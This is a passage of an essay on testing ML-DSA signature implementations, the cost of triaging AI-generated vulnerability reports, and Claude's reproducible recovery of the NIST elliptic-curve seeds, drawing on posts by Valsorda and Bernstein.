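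A byte-for-byte comparison with independently produced signatures would probably have caught it. Valsorda made such a comparison for the Go code, which makes it better tested than many libraries. The comparison is awkward because ML-DSA signing is randomised by default, so signing the same message twice gives two different signatures. In 2023, Valsorda suggested writing each randomised function to take its random bytes as an input, which a test can then fix. Bernstein prefers to leave the functions unchanged and replace the library's random number generator with a predictable one during tests. Either method would work, but the test suites Bernstein looked at were typically much less strict.

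These bugs mark a limit to Valsorda's argument that there is no need to trust the agent, which assumes that the agent names a suspicious line. When an agent goes through the signing code and reports nothing, the programmer has no claim to check and can only decide how much the silence is worth. A false alarm wastes an hour or two. A false all-clear could leave users with forgeable signatures for years: Bernstein cites a study of OpenSSL and two other libraries in which vulnerabilities stayed exploitable for five years on average. (Valsorda's 2025 post is about debugging and makes no claim about all-clears.)

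Valsorda and Bernstein disagree about how much such bugs should worry users. Valsorda, whom Bernstein quotes, expects "exceedingly few bugs" in ML-DSA implementations and advises deploying ML-DSA-44 alone, because adding a classical signature would slow the migration. Bernstein calls this reasoning flawed and wants every ML-DSA signature paired with one from Ed25519, an older elliptic-curve scheme that Bernstein helped design, so that an attacker would usually have to break both. Bernstein estimates that severe bugs will leave about 18 percent of ML-DSA keys breakable in 2027, compared with about 4 percent of keys that use both schemes.

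The 18 percent figure is very uncertain. It is based on vulnerability rates in other cryptographic software between 2010 and 2020, and Bernstein declines to guess whether AI will remove bugs faster than it adds them. He also lists eight vulnerability announcements for newer Dilithium software and counts none as severe, though the code is too new for that to be very reassuring. But the security argument for a second signature would still hold if the figure were much lower, since breaking two schemes is usually harder than breaking one.

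### Testing the tests

Valsorda's confidence comes from testing, and much of the work on ML-DSA went into the tests. Besides the faulty NIST vectors and the gap in Wycheproof, he found a bug in libcrux, a formally verified Rust library, that caused incorrect ML-DSA output on one server.

A wrong test vector makes correct code fail, and can send a programmer or an agent looking for a bug that doesn't exist. A gap in coverage is worse, because faulty code passes without warning. The libcrux bug, which Valsorda gave two exclamation marks, was the most surprising because formal verification is supposed to rule out wrong answers. It means a computer has checked a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification.

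Valsorda ran into the libcrux bug while using the library to generate a test vector with 60 million iterations. Such a vector combines the outputs of all its tests into one hash, so a project can run an enormous number of tests but store only a few bytes. Running that many tests helps catch bugs that appear only on rare inputs. Bernstein mentions another ML-DSA library that occasionally produced faulty signatures. Its developers released it without testing enough inputs to notice.

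Even millions of test inputs don't help if none of them triggers the mistake. Mutation testing looks for such gaps by adding bugs to the code on purpose and checking whether the tests fail. If they still pass, a test is missing.

This method also misses some bugs. If a programmer forgets to make Verify check that the coefficients of z are small enough, every genuine signature still passes, and the missing check has no line in which to plant a bug.

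Valsorda worked around this problem in 2026 by writing a second verifier from scratch in Python. He planned to plant bugs in the Python version, see whether the tests caught them, and carry any new tests back to Go. In the example above, removing the size check from the Python code would show that no test covers it. A new test with an oversized z would then reveal the omission in Go. Python is also different enough from Go that the two versions are less likely to share a mistake.

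The tests exercise 96 percent of the branches in the Python code, but a test can run a faulty line and still pass. Valsorda puts more weight on the mutations, and the tests caught every one that "I (and Claude) could think of".

Asking Claude for mutations requires as little trust as asking it for a diagnosis. A pointless suggestion wastes a test run, and a good one exposes a missing test no matter who thought of it. But the results don't show how many mutations Valsorda and Claude both missed.

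The Python program also only verifies signatures, whereas Bernstein's slips are in signing. Valsorda notes that Python may be a poor fit for code that handles secrets, because it is hard to keep its running time from depending on them. That doesn't matter if the program only produces expected answers for tests, and Bernstein recommends an independent Python version for this purpose. Bernstein thinks it would have had a much better chance of catching the 2017 bug, because so many mistakes in fast C code come from trying to make it fast.

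### Cheap findings, costly checks

In 2025 a single success by Claude Code had surprised Valsorda. By June 2026 the assessment was far stronger. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, wrote that language models "are as good as almost any security researcher" and that anyone can run them, attackers included. (A footnote concedes that not quite anyone can, and gives the open models one to three months to catch up.)

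The post is about how open source projects should treat people who report security holes. Maintainers may ignore ordinary feedback, but Valsorda used to teach new members of the Go Security team that vulnerability reports were an exception. The reporter offered a rare insight and kept it confidential until a fix was ready. In return, the project owed a quick response and public credit. Valsorda now thinks this exchange is no longer justified, because maintainers can get the insight by running a model themselves, and secrecy protects much less when attackers can do the same.

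The ability to assess which findings are real remains scarce. Valsorda estimates that a project's security inbox now has about the same ratio of signal to noise as a model's raw output, and thinks outsiders can't help much with sorting it unless the maintainers already trust them. The job is therefore triage, quick fixes and prevention. Valsorda adds, a little reluctantly, that everyone should figure out how to run model analysis in CI (continuous integration, automated checks that run whenever code changes).

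This resembles the agent that Valsorda wished for in 2025, which would start whenever tests failed. But an analysis in CI would also have to examine code whose tests pass, and there the cost of the help depends on a different sum:

checking time per real bug = time to assess one finding ÷ share of findings that are real.

If an assessment takes 30 minutes and one finding in ten is real, each real bug takes five hours of checking. A cheaper or faster model doesn't reduce that time unless it also raises the share of real findings. In 2025 Valsorda spent little time checking, because each session had a real bug to find and a test took seconds to run. Since then, it has become easy for anyone to generate findings, but checking them still takes a lot of work.

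One remedy is to require a new failing test with every finding, such as a program that forges a signature. Bernstein's first demonstration provided such a test for the 2017 Dilithium mistake. The Dilithium team had said the mistake was easy to exploit but had not published a demonstration.

A failing test can prove that a defect exists, but somebody still has to judge whether it matters, as a reply from William Woodruff shows. Woodruff, who put the Python verifier on Python's package index, triages well over a dozen vulnerability reports a week. Many describe a genuine defect whose effect on a typical user is unclear. The volume has made Woodruff much less inclined to coordinate confidentially with reporters. Its one advantage is that a project can ban people who send rubbish and wait for a better model to report the same bug properly.

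Valsorda answered three other replies:

- Avery Pennarun doubted that projects should reorganise around the current flood. The only stable outcome, Pennarun argued, is that developers release fewer vulnerabilities, after which finding them will be hard again. Valsorda expects the flood to last at least as long as models keep improving, but called the post an observation about the present more than a long-term prediction.
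- Frederik Braun objected that some reports are still special, and that projects should publish what they defend against and get better at verifying reports, so that people can meet a higher bar. Valsorda agreed, and suggested that security teams may have to become good at sorting special reports from the rest quickly.
- Juho Forsén, one of the most prolific reporters of security issues in Go, wanted projects to lean harder on trust relationships with individual researchers. Valsorda granted that this would have been worthwhile with Forsén, but wasn't sure it would pay off often enough, much as training new contributors doesn't always pay when they may leave after a month or two.

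Forsén's proposal deserves more weight than Valsorda gives it. If checking is the bottleneck, a reporter whose findings have usually been right is valuable because the maintainers can spend less time checking each finding.

### A finding that anyone can rerun

Some AI findings in cryptography are much harder to check than others. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of the cipher AES. Anyone can test a key-recovery attack by running it on a small enough version of the scheme. When an attack needs more computation than anybody has, specialists must check the reasoning instead.

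In October 2026 Claude produced a result at the easy end of this range. It concerned the NIST elliptic curves, on which much of the web's security depends. In the late 1990s the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied a seed for each curve, a 20-byte number that is hashed to determine part of the curve, without explaining where the seeds came from. Some people feared the agency had picked seeds that produced secretly weak curves. According to rumour, the NSA's Jerry Solinas had hashed an English sentence, something like "Jerry deserves a raise", and then forgotten the wording. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* (2023), Valsorda offered $12,288 for the missing inputs, or three times as much if the winner gave the money to charity.

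*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the sentence theory, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. Leaving out the theory, which was wrong, may have helped. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes the answer as "just timestamps". Anthropic's team gave the tripled prize to the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, a provider of free website certificates.

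In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) explains the procedure and links to a Go program written to verify it. Whoever made the seeds started drand48, a standard random number generator, from the computer's clock. They tried each 20 bytes of output as a seed and moved on if the resulting curve was not valid. When the generator starts from 871,696,354, the clock value for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the seed that NIST published for the curve P-256.

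Such a match can't plausibly be a coincidence. Two years contain about 2^26 seconds, and allowing 2^13 candidates for each second gives 2^39 possible seeds, while a 20-byte number can take 2^160 values. The odds of an accidental match are therefore about 1 in 2^121. The program reproduces the seeds of all five curves in the bounty, and a sceptic can run it without trusting Claude, Anthropic or Valsorda.

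It takes more judgement to decide what the result implies for the safety of the curves. At the timestamps Valsorda lists, the procedure yields 21 acceptable seeds, but only 10 appeared in the standards, and nobody has found a good reason why the other 11 did not. Valsorda argues that this leaves too little room for a backdoor. Even if the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 valid candidates, it would have had only about 2^30 options. In 2017, Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a technique for reaching a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it relied on 2^70 options. Valsorda considers 16 candidates a generous allowance for the unexplained omissions, though rerunning the program can't confirm this.
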